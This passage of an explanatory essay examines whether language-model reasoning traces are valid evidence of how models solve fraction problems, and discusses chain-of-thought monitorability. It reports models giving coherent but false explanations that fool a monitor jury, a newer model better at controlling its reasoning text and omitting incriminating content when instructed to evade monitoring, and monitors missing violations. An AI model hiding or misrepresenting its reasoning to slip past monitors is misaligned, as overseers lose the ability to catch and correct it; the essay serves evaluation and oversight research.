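GPT-4o mini was by far the worst at solving the problems, but its traces matched the experts' table best. The agreement percentages are also less impressive than they look, because the experts' table contains 32 ones, so a table with a 1 in every cell would agree with it on 72.7% of cells. Claude Haiku's traces did no better than that.

Agreement mostly persisted when Zhang and colleagues changed the numbers in the problems, which suggests that the direct tables did not do well just because the models had seen the published table in training. The researchers could not rule out memorization for Claude Haiku at low temperatures.

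The traces also varied more between runs. On average, about 18 of the 44 cells changed at least once in 100 runs, compared with 11 for the direct tables. This is a strict measure, because one unusual run is enough for a cell to count. The most common complete table appeared in 4.4% of the runs with traces and 54% of the direct runs. That comparison overstates the traces' variability, because the models produced each row separately. Even if each of the 11 rows independently came out the same way 80% of the time, the same complete table would appear in only $0.8^{11}$, or about 9%, of runs.

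### Why the tables differed

Zhang and colleagues looked closely at one table from each model's traces. In 29 of 32 disagreements, the experts judged that a problem required a skill the model had not labelled. Sixteen of these involved the skill of simplifying, on the same four problems.

The experts had classified types of problem, while the models worked with particular numbers, and the results may have needed no simplifying. The prompt also told the models to label a result [Other] if it was already in its simplest form. When Zhang and colleagues removed the labelling rules for Claude Haiku, most of the affected cells changed. When they required the final answer to be a mixed number in another check, the model added skill labels that the problems didn't call for, while its accuracy stayed the same. The labels therefore depended partly on the instructions, as Ericsson and Simon would expect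 of requested explanations.

The experts could be wrong too, since two statistical methods that used people's actual answers suggested that two of those four problems do not require simplifying. The table from DeepSeek's traces fitted the answers as well as the experts' table did, but using it changed the set of skills attributed to 36% of the test takers. The answers can't settle every dispute, because all 11 problems require A1, and someone who lacks A1 can't show whether they have the other skills.

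For this purpose, it may not matter how the model really solved a problem. A teacher can use a textbook solution to see which skills it requires without asking whether the author thought that way. A trace can similarly be part of a task analysis, though a good analysis would also include the improper fractions. Zhang and colleagues go further and describe the traces as response-process evidence for the models' table entries. The traces are such evidence only for how the models filled in the table, not for how pupils subtract.

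### When the model takes the test

In a benchmark, the model is the test taker, so how it reaches its answers can matter. The current *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations published in 2014, treat validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) lists the *Standards*' five sources of evidence: the test's content, the response processes, the pattern of answers across questions, how scores relate to other measures, and the consequences of using the scores. Evidence that a test is valid for people doesn't automatically carry over to models, because changing who takes the test can change what the score means.

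Lin calls the main difficulty *mechanistic substitution*, in which a model produces the answer by a different process from the one assumed when interpreting the score. Lin's examples include a test of whether people recognise when someone has unknowingly said something tactless. LLaMA2-70B did better than humans and GPT-4, but it was biased towards saying that characters did not know things, and it failed to adjust when researchers added stories in which the character did know. The researchers discovered the substitution by changing the questions, which gave stronger evidence than a sensible explanation from the model would have.

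Lin attributes such answers to statistical pattern matching. That may be right for a questionnaire about anxiety, where human experience is part of what the test measures. The explanation is less conclusive for fraction problems, because a network that predicts tokens could also have learned a general rule for subtracting fractions. Zhang and colleagues report a 2024 finding by Hu and colleagues that transformers solved mathematical problems mainly by matching them to similar cases, even when they wrote out their working. This may not hold for every model.

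The evidence an evaluator needs depends on the claim. A score is enough to show that a model solved most of the problems on a test. But if the evaluator claims that the model can borrow when subtracting, and will therefore be able to handle unfamiliar fractions, they also need evidence of how it solved the problems.

Having another model read the traces doesn't remove the difficulty. Li and colleagues argue that faithfulness and monitorability need separate evidence. Monitorability is the extent to which a particular monitor can detect something from the trace or answer. A faithful trace might be too difficult for the monitor to judge, and a monitor might succeed without the trace.

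Researchers tested a jury of three OpenAI models on other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The jury received the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and classified each analysis as correct, partly correct or incorrect. For the analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the jury was right 42% of the time, while labeling every analysis "correct" would have been right 53% of the time.

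In one case, the model claimed that null characters inside a piece of text would make a program reserve too little memory for two copies of it. The explanation was coherent, and the jury accepted it unanimously. Two human reviewers rejected it because the flaw did not exist. The functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it.

### Checks for an evaluator

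Suppose an evaluator wants to claim that a model solves problems like 4 4/12 − 2 7/12 by borrowing. Four checks would make the traces more useful as evidence:

1. **Code the steps against outside criteria.** The evaluator should decide in advance what counts as borrowing, check the arithmetic separately, and have a person code some traces without seeing the model's labels. Zhang and colleagues did not have anyone code the labels independently. For a supposed flaw in a program, Li and colleagues suggest running the attack to see whether it works.

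2. **Sample many runs and report how much they vary.** Choosing the most probable token each time is not a reliable substitute. At temperature 0, 26 of the 44 cells in DeepSeek's tables still changed at least once. Nor does a majority vote solve everything. According to Zhang and colleagues, Kim found in 2026 that people's estimated skills could depend on which run produced the table, even after voting across runs. Lin also warns that 1,000 answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from 1,000 people, because they all come from the same network.

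3. **Run the problems without written reasoning.** If the model still gets them right, it may not have needed the borrowing steps, though this is not a true silent control. The evaluator should include new numbers, so that a remembered answer does not look like skill.

4. **Edit the traces.** If the evaluator changes 3 16/12 to 3 15/12 and the model continues from there to 1 2/3, it has probably used the number it read. If it still answers 1 3/4, it may have corrected the mistake or never used the step.

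Each kind of edit can miss something. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) therefore recommend a set of tests that includes planted hints, changes to the reasoning and paraphrases. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each disclosed only part of what such a set would cover.

Li and colleagues propose that researchers state which links in their argument they have tested and which they have only assumed. In Reasoning-Trace Analysis, the link from labels to table would count as tested, and the link from the model's computation to its labels would count as assumed.

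### Full traces and summaries

An evaluator also has to say whether they read the full reasoning trace or a summary, since some developers show users only a summary. Li and colleagues point out that a summary can remove hesitation and backtracking, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. A summary of GPT-4o mini's work on 4 5/12 − 2 7/12 might show only that it borrowed and then subtracted, omitting the −2/12 that led it to borrow. Its method would then look the same as the other models'.

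Summaries are especially unsuitable for editing experiments, because the model didn't continue from the summary when it produced its answer. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders access to the full traces. They acknowledge that developers have reasons not to publish the traces, since competitors could train models on them and some contain dangerous information. But limited access is possible, as several developers shared full traces with the evaluation organisation METR in a pilot study.

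Full traces can still be hard to read. Davies and Bearman note that when OpenAI published the reasoning of some misbehaving agents, it added plain-language interpretations. An evaluator who codes these interpretations rather than the original traces should say so, because the interpretations already reflect someone's judgment about what the traces mean.

More text doesn't always help a monitor. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, describes a British test in which one OpenAI model looked for violations by another. It missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full trace. The published results don't explain the difference or give the number of cases, so they are a reason to test monitors with and without traces rather than to hide traces from them.

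### A new version needs new evidence

Lin argues that evidence of reliability for one version of a model does not apply to the next. In test construction, for example, Zhang and colleagues report that Fan and colleagues compared models' tables for a reading test with a validated table and found that newer versions agreed with it less.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented models' poor control over their reasoning text as reassuring for safety. That September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model could control this text better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI concluded that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's.

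These findings came largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra's written steps for an ordinary fraction problem are less faithful. But Davies and Bearman also quote OpenAI's statement that the range of tasks Astra can complete without written reasoning "is greatly expanded". An evaluator who found that an older model needed its written steps therefore cannot assume that Astra needs them for the same problems.

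Later reports suggest that this will continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki (2026) links better initial training and some architecture changes to stronger performance without written reasoning, and expects models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in the models it tests before release.

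The changes that developers report in newer models don't all go in the same direction. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its earlier models but, after adjusting for length, no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at controlling its reasoning text. In internal tests, Anthropic found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models. An evaluator therefore can't adjust old results for a general trend and has to rerun the checks on the new version.
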